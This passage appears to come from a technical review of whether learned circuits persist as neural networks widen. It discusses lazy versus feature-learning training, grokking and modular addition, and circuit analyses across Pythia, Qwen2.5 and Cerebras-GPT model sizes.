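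In the same experiments, when some features were more frequent than others, the model represented the most frequent ones first and added the rest as it widened. This suggests that circuits that use only common features are the most likely to keep those features in a wider network. But the toy model only reconstructs its input, so it can't show whether a wider network would combine the same features into a different algorithm.

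This last premise also overlaps with the claim that the narrow model is close to the limit. A narrow model that ignores some of the features a wide model uses is not close to the limit, and its feature kernel would differ on inputs where those features are active. But if such inputs are rare, the difference may barely affect the average loss or the average kernel similarity.

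## Small tasks where lazy and feature-learning networks find different solutions

For a few small tasks, unlike most, researchers can write down a solution by hand and check whether training produced it, so they can see how the training regime affects the solution. Most of these experiments vary the richness or the initial weights at a fixed width. Their results apply to wider networks only if the scaling rule makes extra width have the same effect as those changes.

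### Deciding whether two symbols are the same

Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, trained two-layer ReLU networks to decide whether two vectors are identical. Each vector, called a symbol, is a random list of $d$ numbers. They drew $L$ symbols before training and built all the training pairs from them, half with identical symbols and half with different ones. The test pairs contained only new symbols, so a network could not solve them by memorizing the training pairs.

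The network receives the two symbols $z_1$ and $z_2$ end to end, so each hidden unit has one set of weights for each symbol. Tong and Pehlevan first constructed a solution with only four hidden units. Take any fixed vector $u$ and let the units compute $u\cdot(z_1+z_2)$, $-u\cdot(z_1+z_2)$, $u\cdot(z_1-z_2)$ and $-u\cdot(z_1-z_2)$. Give the two units that add the symbols an output weight of 1 and the two that subtract them an output weight of $-\rho$. Since ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, each pair of units adds up to an absolute value, and the output is

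$$f=|u\cdot(z_1+z_2)|-\rho\,|u\cdot(z_1-z_2)|.$$

If the symbols are equal, the subtracted term is zero and the output is positive. If they differ, the two absolute values are random numbers of similar size, so $\rho$ must be larger than one for the output to usually be negative. The probability of a correct answer on a differing pair is $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arctan\rho$, which is 63% for $\rho=1.5$ and 94% for $\rho=10$. A network with many such units, each using a different $u$, can do well with a smaller $\rho$ because it averages over many comparisons.

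This solution leaves a recognizable pattern in the weights. In units with a positive output weight, the weights for the two symbols are parallel, meaning that they point in the same direction. In units with a negative output weight, they are antiparallel. Tong and Pehlevan found this pattern in networks trained at richness 1, which in their setup is μP. The negative output weights were generally larger than the positive ones, as the solution requires. They also proved that the pattern maximizes the average margin between the two classes in a simpler network with quadratic activations, fixed output weights and unlimited training symbols. For ReLU networks, they used a heuristic argument to estimate the accuracy on new symbols:

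$$\text{accuracy}\approx\frac12+\frac12\,\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2(L^2-L)}{13(\pi-2)}}\right)\qquad\text{for }L\ge 3,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The estimate is 91% for three training symbols, 97% for five and over 99.9% for ten. It agreed closely with their simulations, in which the length of the symbols made no difference.

A lazy network can't line up its weights like this, but it can still use the statistics of the input. For example, the sum of all the numbers in the input has a variance of 4 when the symbols are equal and 2 when they differ. Tong and Pehlevan proved that the error of an infinitely wide lazy network on new symbols is at most of order $e^{-L/d^2}$. If the symbols are twice as long, the network needs four times as many training symbols to keep this bound constant. The bound is a worst case, but the simulations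 followed a similar pattern, and lazy networks often needed hundreds or thousands of training symbols.

These experiments varied richness but did not compare widths. The networks had between 1,024 and 4,096 hidden units, depending on the task. The laziest network had a richness of $10^{-5}$. Under NTK parameterization, richness falls with width $n$ as $n^{-1/2}$, so a network would have to be about ten billion units wide to be that lazy, while a width of 16,384 gives a richness of about 0.008. The number of symbols needed also rose as richness fell through intermediate values. A wide network in NTK parameterization should therefore need more symbols than a narrow one, but probably not as many as the laziest network did.

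Tong and Pehlevan found similar differences in two image tasks. In one, the network compared two patterns of black and white pixels. In the other, it compared two shapes made of five squares, which counted as the same if one was a rotated copy of the other. Richer networks needed fewer training patterns or shapes and handled larger images better, and their weights showed counterparts of the parallel and antiparallel pattern. In a third task, the network had to decide whether two photographs belonged to the same class. Richer networks tended to do better there too, but the richest one did worst, possibly because it overfitted to the limited number of images.

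### Composing two operations or memorizing pairs

The next task needs two steps. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, trained transformers on sequences that contained a number $x$, followed by two operation tokens, among other numbers that the model had to ignore. There were four operations:

- Token 1 adds 5.
- Token 2 adds 1.
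- Token 3 subtracts 2.
- Token 4 subtracts 8.

The tokens form 16 ordered pairs. For 14 of them, the correct answer was the result of applying both operations. For the pair (3, 4), the researchers deliberately trained the model on a wrong answer, $x-6$ instead of $x-10$. They held back the pair (4, 3) for testing. If $x=50$, a model that has learned the separate operations and composes them should answer 40 for (4, 3), while one that has learned to treat a pair and its mirror image as the same should answer 44.

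Models with small initial weights tended to compose the operations, while models with larger weights tended to give the mirror image's answer. With very large initial weights, deep models failed even on pairs they had seen. Zhang and colleagues saw the same trend in GPT-2. For each initial scale and depth, they trained with nine learning rates and recorded the highest accuracy for each of the two answers. The results therefore show which solutions models can reach at a given scale, but are weaker evidence of what a typical run would find.

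Zhang and colleagues also looked at how information moved through two-layer models. In a model that gave the mirror image's answer, the first attention layer combined the two operations and moved the result to the last token. This gave (3, 4) and (4, 3) the same representation, and the second layer then brought in the number. Such a model has to memorize ten functions, one for each unordered pair, while a composing model needs only the four single operations. They suggest that a model with small initial weights has to enlarge them gradually to fit the data, and so tends to find the solution with the fewest separate functions.

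Large initial weights usually make training lazier, but the model that treats mirror images as the same is not lazy in the strict sense. It relies on attention to particular tokens and on a representation that merges two pairs. A randomly initialized network would probably have neither, so the choice here is between two learned circuits.

### An initialization exponent is also a rule for width

The initial weights in these experiments had a standard deviation of $d^{-g}$, where $d$ is now the number of inputs to a layer. Zhang and colleagues call the exponent $\gamma$, but $g$ avoids confusion with richness. Standard initialization corresponds to $g=\tfrac12$. For any other value, the initial scale relative to the standard one is

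$$\frac{d^{-g}}{d^{-1/2}}=d^{\,1/2-g},$$

which changes with width:

| Exponent $g$ | Relative scale at $d=256$ | Relative scale at $d=4{,}096$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

At $g=0.8$, widening the model from 256 to 4,096 cuts the relative scale of the initial weights from 0.19 to about 0.44 times that value. Keeping it at 0.19 would require lowering $g$ to 0.7. Fixing $g$ at any value other than $\tfrac12$ therefore makes the relative scale depend on width. Widening makes the initial weights relatively smaller if $g$ is larger than $\tfrac12$, which should favour feature learning, and has the opposite effect if $g$ is smaller.

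Zhang and colleagues varied the initial scale and depth in their main comparison, so it does not show what happens when the same model gets wider. In GPT-2, a smaller range of exponents was enough to switch between the solutions, which they attribute to model size. The formula suggests one reason, since a given change in $g$ has a larger effect in a wider layer. But GPT-2 also differs from their other models in depth and number of heads.

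### Small initial weights are not always better

Later work combined initialization with weight decay. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, credits a 2025 paper by Zhang and co-authors with recommending small initial weights and enough weight decay. Ali tested this on a variant of the task with eight operations, each a fixed random rearrangement of 16 symbols. The model trained on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of operations and had to compose the other 19 without training on them.

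Ali multiplied the standard initial scale by a constant, whereas the multiplier set by $g$ depends on width. The main experiments all used two-layer models of width 64 and varied only the initialization and training settings. Without weight decay, accuracy on the new pairs was only 0.13 to 0.17 at every initial scale. The best average accuracy was 0.90, with moderate weight decay and 0.8 times the standard scale, which corresponds to $g\approx0.55$ at this width.

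Smaller initial weights made the result less reliable. At 1.1 times the standard scale, all 12 runs, each with a different random seed, reached an accuracy of at least 0.84. At 0.5 times the standard scale ($g\approx0.67$), only 8 of 12 got above 0.5. Ali explains this with a simplified attention model in which the part that composes operations grows at a rate proportional to the square of the initial scale, while the memorizing part's growth rate does not depend on that scale. If the initial weights are too small, the composing part may not develop before training ends.

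The timing of weight decay also mattered. In 20,000-step training runs, applying it for only 5,000 steps in the middle worked about as well (accuracy up to 0.93) as applying it throughout (0.91). Applying it only in the first or last 5,000 steps gave about 0.15. Starting the early window 100 steps later raised the average accuracy to 0.61, and starting it 400 steps later raised it to 0.93. The effect also appeared in four-layer models and with SGD instead of AdamW. It did not appear in SCAN, a task of translating commands into actions, which the models failed to solve under any schedule.

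The solution therefore depends on more than the initial scale. Two models of different widths could start at the same relative scale and still end up with different circuits if weight decay takes effect at different stages of their training.

### Modular addition and the Fourier solution

The best-understood task of this kind is addition modulo a number $p$, in which the network has to output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$. For $p=97$, 90 plus 10 gives 3. The network has a separate input for each possible value of $a$ and each possible value of $b$, so the inputs don't encode the order of the numbers, such as 4 coming after 3.

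Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down an explicit solution for a two-layer network with quadratic activations. Each hidden unit has a frequency $k$ and turns both inputs into waves:

$$h=\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k a}{p}+\alpha\Big)+\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k b}{p}+\beta\Big).$$

The phases $\alpha$ and $\beta$ shift the waves and are random for each unit. Squaring $h$ multiplies the two waves, and the product of two cosines contains a cosine of the sum of their angles. One part of the activation is therefore

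$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k(a+b)}{p}+\alpha+\beta\Big),$$

which depends on the sum that the network needs. For each possible answer $c$, the unit has an output weight of $\cos(2\pi kc/p+\alpha+\beta)$. Multiplying this weight by the activation gives a term proportional to $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, from which the phases have disappeared. This term is largest when $c$ is the correct answer.

One frequency is not enough to identify the answer reliably. With $p=97$ and $k=1$, the cosine is 1 for the correct answer and 0.998 for the numbers on either side of it. Summing the cosines over all 48 different nonzero frequencies gives 48 for the correct answer and exactly $-\tfrac12$ for every other answer.

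The multiplication also produces unwanted terms, such as ones that depend on $a-b$. These terms still contain the random phases, so they mostly cancel when the network has many units. In a network of $n$ units, the sum of the useful terms grows in proportion to $n$, while the sum of the unwanted ones grows roughly as $\sqrt n$. Widening the network from 256 to 16,384 units therefore makes the unwanted terms about 8 times smaller relative to the useful ones.

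Gromov trained networks of different widths, multiplying the output by $1/n$ as in mean-field parameterization, which allows feature learning at infinite width. Plain gradient descent and AdamW both found approximately Gromov's explicit solution, with periodic weights and phases that roughly obeyed the required relation. Accuracy on new pairs increased with width, both in the trained networks and in a network with his explicit weights and random phases. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy at a smaller width because training can adjust the phases so that the unwanted terms cancel better.

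Extra width added more copies of the same features, not new kinds of features. With $p=97$, a network of 256 units contains about 5 copies of each frequency on average, and one of 16,384 units contains about 340. Copies of the same frequency have different phases, and the additional copies improve the answer by cancelling more of the unwanted terms.

### Grokking as a move from lazy to rich training

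Networks that learn modular addition often first fit the training examples perfectly while doing badly on new ones. After much more training, their accuracy on new examples rises sharply. Alethea Power and co-authors named this grokking in 2022. A year later, Neel Nanda and co-authors reverse-engineered a Fourier circuit that forms in a one-layer transformer during grokking.

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) proposed that such networks start out lazy, fitting the training examples as well as they can with their initial features, and only later develop features that generalize.

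Kumar and his co-authors analyzed this in a simpler task, where a two-layer network has $d$ inputs and must learn the square of one weighted sum of them. The network's initial kernel strongly favours linear functions, with eigenvalues of order $1/d$ for these and only $1/d^2$ for most quadratic ones. A lazy network therefore needs about $d^2$ examples to learn the target, whereas a feature-learning one needs only about $d$. With 100 inputs, and ignoring constants, the lazy network needs 10,000 examples and the feature-learning one needs 100. With a dataset between these sizes, the network can generalize, but only if its features change.

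In the experiments, the network first learned a linear function that improved its fit to the training examples but worsened its predictions on new ones. Later, its hidden weights turned towards the direction that the target depended on, and its loss on new examples fell. The network never generalized with 50 training examples, generalized late with 120, and generalized without delay with 500.

The delay depended on the output multiplier, written $m$ here, which is the inverse of richness up to a constant. A large $m$ made the delay longer, while a small one removed it. Kumar and colleagues adjusted the learning rate for each $m$ so that early training ran at a similar speed in all cases. They found the same effect in a modular addition network with 100 hidden units, trained with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and could also control the delay in a one-layer transformer.

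They also varied how hard the task was for the initial kernel, keeping the multiplier fixed, by replacing the training labels with one of the kernel's eigenvectors. The network generalized at once with the eigenvector that had the largest eigenvalue, grokked with the one that had the 70th largest, and failed to generalize with the one that had the 100th largest. So this kind of grokking requires a network that starts out lazy and has initial features that suit the task poorly.

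These experiments also count against a competing explanation. Vikrant Varma and co-authors argued in 2023 that weight decay gradually favours a generalizing circuit over a memorizing one because the generalizing circuit can produce the same output with smaller weights. But Kumar and colleagues trained their modular addition network without weight decay, and the total size of its weights increased during training. Gromov also saw the weights start to grow when his networks began to generalize. Grokking therefore doesn't require weight decay, although weight decay can cause it or speed it up.

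### Whether wider networks generalize later

If laziness delays generalization and widening makes a network lazier, a wider network should grok later. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, found the opposite, though the effect was small. Kataria trained networks with two hidden layers on modular addition and division, at widths of 128, 256 and 512, with many combinations of training settings. Of 356 completed runs, 297 reached at least 95% accuracy on new examples. In these runs, the number of steps needed to get there was approximately

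$$T\propto n^{-0.27}\,D^{-2.04}\,\eta^{-0.50}\,\lambda^{-0.64},$$

where $n$ is the width, $D$ the fraction of all possible examples used for training, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. Doubling the width divided the number of steps by about 1.2. Doubling the training data divided it by about 4.

The exponent for width has a standard error of 0.10 and rests on only three widths. It also varied between $-0.19$ and $-0.29$ depending on the accuracy that counted as generalization. Even so, nothing in these results suggests that widening causes a large delay. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

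| | Kumar and colleagues, modular addition | Gromov | Kataria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | output multiplier | width, amount of data, optimizer | width, amount of data, learning rate, weight decay |
| Width | 100 | several | 128, 256 and 512 |
| Optimizer | gradient descent | gradient descent, AdamW and others | AdamW |
| Weight decay | none | none in the basic setup | 0.1 to 3 |
| Scaling rule | fixed width | mean-field output scaling | not stated |
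| Effect of width measured | – | accuracy on new examples | steps until generalization |

Whether widening a network should lengthen the delay depends on the scaling rule. Under NTK parameterization with gradient descent, widening a network from 128 to 512 units halves its richness. This is like doubling the multiplier $m$, so it should lengthen the delay. Under μP, the richness stays the same, so the account by Kumar and colleagues predicts no such increase. They varied laziness at a fixed width, so Kataria's result does not contradict their measurements.

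The optimizer is the most plausible explanation for the negative exponent, which means the wider networks were slightly faster. With Adam at a fixed learning rate, a hidden unit changes more per step in a wider network because it sums more weight changes of the same size. Kataria used the same set of learning rates at every width, so if the networks had standard initial weights, the wider ones probably learned features faster rather than becoming lazier. However, Kataria does not say how the weights were initialized.

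Weight decay may explain why width mattered so little. It shrinks the initial weights over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps regardless of width, or roughly 330 steps with a learning rate of 0.003 and a decay of 1. A network whose initial weights are disappearing can't stay lazy for long. In a more speculative part of their work, Kumar and colleagues showed that weight decay and laziness have opposite effects on the grokking delay. They removed the delay in a one-layer transformer by increasing its weight decay from 1 to 5, then restored it by raising the output multiplier from 0.5 to 1.4.

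But decay can't be the whole explanation. If the time to generalize depended only on how fast the initial weights shrink, the exponents for learning rate and weight decay would both be $-1$, but Kataria measured $-0.50$ and $-0.64$. The delays also may not all come from lazy training. Kumar and colleagues found that a transformer trained with AdamW quickly departed from its linear approximation but generalized much later. They conclude that a move from lazy to rich training is sufficient for delayed generalization but not necessary.

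The comparison is harder still because Kataria's exponent describes the total number of steps until generalization, including those needed to memorize the training examples. If wider networks memorize faster, the total could fall while the delay after memorization stays the same. Kataria also reports that wider networks benefit more from a high learning rate and are less sensitive to weight decay, but the signs of the fitted coefficients imply the opposite in both cases, so these results are not a reliable guide to which explanation is right.

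A cleaner test would be to train networks of several widths by gradient descent without weight decay, once under NTK parameterization and once under μP. The lazy-to-rich account predicts that the delay will grow with width only under NTK parameterization.

### Whether the extra units are spare

Gromov's result could suggest that a wide network contains the narrow network's solution plus spare units. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how complex the solution is, using the local learning coefficient, which describes how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss near its minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume of weight settings near the solution with loss within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum falls roughly as $\varepsilon^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the coefficient. A larger $\ell$ means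 that fewer settings work, so the solution is more complex.

For a single weight $w$ with loss $w^2$, the loss is below $\varepsilon$ when $w$ lies between $-\sqrt\varepsilon$ and $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\ell=\tfrac12$. A second weight that has no effect on the loss leaves $\ell$ unchanged. If a wide network were the narrow one plus units with no effect, $\ell$ would stay about the same as the network widened.

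Cullen and colleagues derived a formula for two-layer networks with quadratic activations. For modular addition with $n$ hidden units, a typical solution has

$$\ell=\tfrac12\min\big(n(3p-1),\;p^2(2p+1)\big).$$

Each unit has $3p$ weights, but one combination of them does not count because increasing the input weights and reducing the output weights to match leaves the function unchanged. For $p=97$, each unit adds 145 to the coefficient, a measure of complexity, until the width reaches about 6,300. Further units add nothing because the network can already represent every function of this kind.

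The formula applies to a solution whose units are all active and unrelated. Cullen and colleagues note that a special solution may use fewer distinct units than the network has, in which case the smaller number replaces $n$. Relations between active units can also lower the coefficient. The complexity of the Fourier solution may therefore grow more slowly than the formula gives, because all units with the same frequency are built from the same few waves.

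They also derived a separate formula for the structured solution that networks reach late in training, and tested how it depends on $p$ and on width. A coefficient that still depends on width at this stage is hard to reconcile with a fixed circuit surrounded by idle units, but it is compatible with Gromov's picture, in which every additional copy of a frequency helps cancel unwanted terms. In both accounts, the wide network's solution uses more units than the narrow one's but no new kind of feature.

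Cullen and colleagues interpret grokking as a move from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one with a lower coefficient. Both solutions are at the same width, so this interpretation doesn't conflict with complexity growing with width.

### One algorithm with different components

Gavin McCracken and co-authors claimed in 2025 that networks with different architectures all solve modular addition with one abstract algorithm. This can be true even if the local learning coefficient, which measures the complexity of the solution, increases with width, because the coefficient depends on how many units carry out the algorithm and how precisely their weights must fit together.

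Whether networks of different widths learn the same version of Gromov's solution depends on what is compared. Networks of width 256 and 16,384 use the same algorithm, which turns the inputs into waves, multiplies them and adds up the results. Their outputs are similar but not identical, because the narrow network has larger unwanted terms. Their feature kernels should become more alike as both networks get wider, because the random phases average out. But individual units do not correspond between the two networks, and a network with fewer than 48 units can't devote a separate unit to each of the 48 frequencies for $p=97$.

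Removing one unit eliminates about a fifth of a frequency's contribution at width 256, but only about 0.3% at width 16,384. To remove the same wave from both networks, an experimenter would have to remove every unit with that wave's frequency.

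## Circuits compared across sizes of trained language models

On small artificial tasks, an experimenter can vary one setting at a time, but researchers who compare circuits in language models usually have to use a series of models that someone else has trained. Much of this work uses *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a series of eight transformers built for studying training and scale, with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. The release includes 154 checkpoints of each model, which are copies of its weights saved during training, so researchers can see when a circuit forms.

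### One algorithm from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, extracted circuits from the six Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They chose four tasks that even small models can learn:

- Indirect object identification (IOI): continue "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna".
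- Greater-than: complete a span of years that starts in 1732 and ends in "17" with a number above 32.
- Gendered pronouns: refer back to a named person with "he" or "she".
- Subject-verb agreement: match a verb to its subject when another noun stands between them.

Tigges and colleagues paired each input with a corrupted version that calls for a different answer. They then used a gradient-based method, EAP-IG, to estimate how much the result would change if an edge carried its value from the corrupted input. The circuit was the smallest set of high-scoring edges that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when every other edge carried corrupted values. EAP-IG needs the same number of passes through a model whatever its size, so they could apply it at many checkpoints.

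Tigges and colleagues examined the IOI algorithm most closely. In the 160-million-parameter model, it has three steps. Some heads detect that a name has occurred before. A second group passes this information to "name-mover" heads, which attend to the other name and copy it. "Copy-suppression" heads lower the logit of the repeated name. To test for a step in another model, they disabled the heads responsible for it and divided the effect by that of disabling every component that could have played the same part. From 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were generally above 50%, and those for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads were above 70%. The smallest model never learned the task. The circuits in the other models differed slightly, because one type of head that detects repeated names was missing from the 160-million-parameter model's circuit but present in the larger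 ones.

Each type of head also appeared at a similar time across models. Induction heads formed in most models soon after 2 billion tokens, and name-mover heads after 2 to 8 billion. However, one head in the 160-million-parameter model became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. The model kept its ability because other heads compensated. If a model can keep the same algorithm while the heads that implement it change, then requiring individual heads to match is too strict a test of whether two models share an algorithm.

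This is good evidence that the algorithm recurs, though the scores measure only steps that researchers already knew. A score of 50% is consistent with a second route that only the larger model uses.

The evidence on circuit size is weaker. Tigges and colleagues counted the heads and MLPs in each circuit and found correlations with model size of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only the one for the greater-than task did. Circuit sizes also fluctuated during training. Larger models have more heads and MLPs, from 54 in the smallest model to 1,056 in the 2.8-billion-parameter one, so a larger circuit may just spread the same computation over more heads.

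### Different circuits from the same model

Before comparing circuits from two models, we need to know how much circuits extracted from the same model differ. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five Pythia models and a copying task. The model saw five random words followed by a sixth, then ten other words, then the first five again, and had to produce the sixth. They tested four conditions that each used words from one frequency band, from rare to very common, and a fifth that mixed the bands in natural proportions. They extracted three circuits per condition from each model, 75 in all, with fresh words each time. Their method, ACDC, goes through the edges one by one and removes those that barely affect the model's predictions.

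| Model | Width | Layers | Heads per layer | Edges in the whole model | Edges in an average circuit | Overlap of two circuits, same band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 512 | 6 | 8 | 1,324 | about 410 | 80% |
| 160M | 768 | 12 | 12 | 11,467 | about 1,410 | 59% |
| 410M | 1,024 | 24 | 16 | 80,581 | about 3,550 | 45% |
| 1B | 2,048 | 16 | 8 | 10,009 | about 910 | 48% |
| 1.4B | 2,048 | 24 | 16 | 80,581 | about 2,260 | 39% |

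The overlap is the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in either circuit. In the largest model, two circuits for the same task and the same kind of word overlapped by only 39%. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less. Edges that appeared in all five conditions made up 65.5% of all edges found in the smallest model but only 15.4% in the largest. These shared edges were fairly stable. Between 57% and 82% of them, depending on the model, appeared in all three extractions, compared with just 1% to 2% of the edges found in only one condition.

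Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that larger models only appear to have more specialized circuits. When they added the edges specific to one band to the shared core, accuracy on the other bands rose by 81% to 97% as much as on the band the edges came from. Edges shared by most conditions, rather than all, recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules that used different components, and their method detected the difference.

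"One mechanism" in the title thus means the computation a given model uses for all these words, not a mechanism shared by all five models, although the previous-token and induction heads belonged mostly to the shared core. The many circuits are interchangeable subgraphs that the extraction method happens to pick out.

A low overlap or a difference in circuit size is therefore not enough to show that models of different widths work differently. For example, the 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of layers and heads, and the wider model's average circuit has about a third fewer edges. But Bayat Makou and colleagues chose a pruning threshold for each model, and the wider model's threshold was 2.5 times higher. A threshold change of that size alone altered the number of edges by a factor of two to three, so at equal thresholds the wider model's circuit might well be the larger one.

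Circuit size also depends on the extraction method, so sizes from different studies are not comparable. In models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy on the copying task, while ACDC circuits with the same number of edges recovered 79% to 99%. Accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when the researchers kept all outgoing edges of each selected component instead of only the selected edges.

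### Attention design and concentrated circuits

Circuits can also differ between models because their architectures differ. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models of roughly similar size. In Pythia, every attention head computes its own queries, keys and values. The values are the information that the head copies. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which six or seven query heads share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance and counted how many had to be removed before the model lost 80% of its performance on a task.

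| Model | IOI | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The factual recall figures are for facts that all three models in a family knew. For the smallest Qwen model, Venkatesh's table and text give different numbers.

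Venkatesh concludes that attention design is a better predictor of how concentrated a circuit is than model size. The gap between the families is large, but part of it probably comes from how heads are counted. Venkatesh explains that removing one shared head in Qwen disrupts every query head that depends on it. Six removals in Qwen2.5-1.5B could therefore affect up to 36 query heads, more than the 22 heads removed from Pythia-1.4B.

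In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both IOI and factual recall was in the first layer. Removing it may damage something that most tasks need rather than a specific circuit. Venkatesh found that removing a random head from a middle layer did no harm, but this doesn't rule out general damage from removing a first-layer head. The families also differ in training data and recipe, and Venkatesh acknowledges that to isolate the effect of attention design, one would need matched models trained with and without grouped queries.

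The choice of test inputs can matter more than model size. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 removals on facts that all three Pythia models knew, but only 4 on the full set of facts it knew. Venkatesh also found no working induction circuit in Pythia-160M, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues measured at least 92.9% accuracy for the same model on their copying task. The results probably differ because Venkatesh's sequences repeated a single token before the answer, while the copying task repeated five words, which gave the model more to match.

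The induction results within Pythia only loosely fit the idea that a wider model spreads a role over more heads. From 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, the total number of heads grew from 384 to 1,024, while the number of removals rose only from 22 to 28. The most important heads therefore remained a small group and became a smaller share of the total.

### Pythia's learning rates

None of these studies was designed to test scaling rules, but the learning rates that Biderman and colleagues list for Pythia show whether to expect lazy or feature-learning training.

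| Model | Width $n$ | Layers | Heads per layer | Learning rate $\eta$ | $\eta\times n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 512 | 6 | 8 | 0.00100 | 0.51 |
| 160M | 768 | 12 | 12 | 0.00060 | 0.46 |
| 410M | 1,024 | 24 | 16 | 0.00030 | 0.31 |
| 1B | 2,048 | 16 | 8 | 0.00030 | 0.61 |
| 1.4B | 2,048 | 24 | 16 | 0.00020 | 0.41 |
| 2.8B | 2,560 | 32 | 32 | 0.00016 | 0.41 |
| 6.9B | 4,096 | 32 | 32 | 0.00012 | 0.49 |
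| 12B | 5,120 | 36 | 40 | 0.00012 | 0.61 |

Each model has one learning rate, which generally falls with size, as is usual under SP. A power law fitted to all eight models gives a rate proportional to about $n^{-0.9}$. Biderman and colleagues trained with Adam, under which a hidden unit's change per step is proportional to $\eta n$. This product, shown in the last column of the table, has no clear trend and varies only by a factor of two while the width grows tenfold. The theory therefore predicts that Pythia's attention and MLP matrices learn features at every size, at least early in training. The change per step for the token embeddings and normalization gains is proportional to $\eta$ alone, so it falls by a factor of about eight from the smallest model to the largest.

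Tigges and colleagues found name-mover heads in models up to a width of 2,560. A lazy transformer could not have formed these heads, so the circuit results agree with the first prediction. Nobody seems to have checked whether the embeddings' slower learning affects Pythia's circuits.

The schedule is weaker evidence about which learning rates are best, because Biderman and colleagues largely took their settings from GPT-3 rather than tuning them for each width. The rate also doesn't depend on width alone, since the 1B and 1.4B models are equally wide but have different rates. The 410M and 1.4B models match in depth and number of heads, as do the 2.8B and 6.9B models. Within these pairs, the rate falls as about $n^{-0.6}$. This is closer to the $n^{-1/2}$ that Haas and colleagues found best for transformers with trainable normalization gains than to the $1/n$ they found without them, but two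 pairs of rounded numbers are too little data to determine the exponent.

### What changes along with width

From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, the number of layers grows from 6 to 36 and the number of heads per layer from 8 to 40. Every model trains on the same 300 billion tokens, so the number of tokens per parameter falls from about 4,300 to about 25. The infinite-width theory also holds the data fixed, so Pythia is closer to its assumptions than a series in which larger models train on more data. But a circuit that takes a lot of data to form could still differ between the small and large models for reasons unrelated to laziness.

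Among the models studied by Tigges and Bayat Makou and their colleagues, Pythia 410M and 1.4B are the best pair for isolating width. The width doubles from 1,024 to 2,048 while the numbers of layers and heads stay the same, so each head grows from 64 to 128 dimensions. Tigges and colleagues found the IOI algorithm in both models. This is the most direct evidence from Pythia that an algorithm persists as width increases, but it covers one doubling and one training run at each width. It also concerns larger heads rather than more heads, and these two ways of widening have different infinite-width limits.

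All the models in the series were scaled up by the same rule. If a circuit recurs from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, we can conclude that it persists under that rule, but we can't tell whether it would recur more or less reliably under μP.

### A model family trained under both rules

In *Cerebras-GPT*, Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023) trained their main series of models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, under SP. They also trained the five sizes up to 2.7 billion under μP, using settings tuned on a 40-million-parameter model. The μP models all used a base learning rate of 0.006, which μP scaled for particular layers, while the SP rate fell from 0.0006 to 0.0002 over the same five sizes.

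The μP models' losses were on average 0.43% lower than the trend for the SP models, only slightly more than the 0.35% that Dey and colleagues give as the typical variation between seeds. Because the losses are similar, any difference between the models' circuits is less likely to arise just because one model is much better at predicting text.

At each of the five sizes, the two versions share their architecture, data and batch size, so researchers could compare circuits under SP and μP directly. Using the series to study width would be harder because other properties change too. As width grows from 768 to 2,560, the number of layers grows from 10 to 32, and head size varies between 64 and 128 dimensions. Dey and colleagues also trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the smallest model read 2.2 billion tokens and the 2.7-billion-parameter model read 53 billion. In Pythia,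 induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens, and name-mover heads sometimes formed only after 8 billion. If these circuits need a similar amount of text here, they may be missing from the smallest Cerebras-GPT models because training stopped too early.

The SP series also differs from SP as defined here. Dey and colleagues gave most weights an initial standard deviation of 0.02 at every width, whereas SP would reduce it from 0.036 at width 768 to 0.020 at width 2,560. Relative to SP, the scale of the initial weights nearly doubles over the five sizes, which could itself affect which solution a model learns.

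No published study appears to have compared circuits between the two versions of Cerebras-GPT, or to have extracted circuits at several widths under both SP and μP in any other models.

### The missing experiment

A controlled comparison would change only the width and the scaling rule. A practical version could use these settings:

| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| Width | 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 |
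| Depth | 12 layers |
| Head dimension | 64, which gives 4 to 64 heads per layer |
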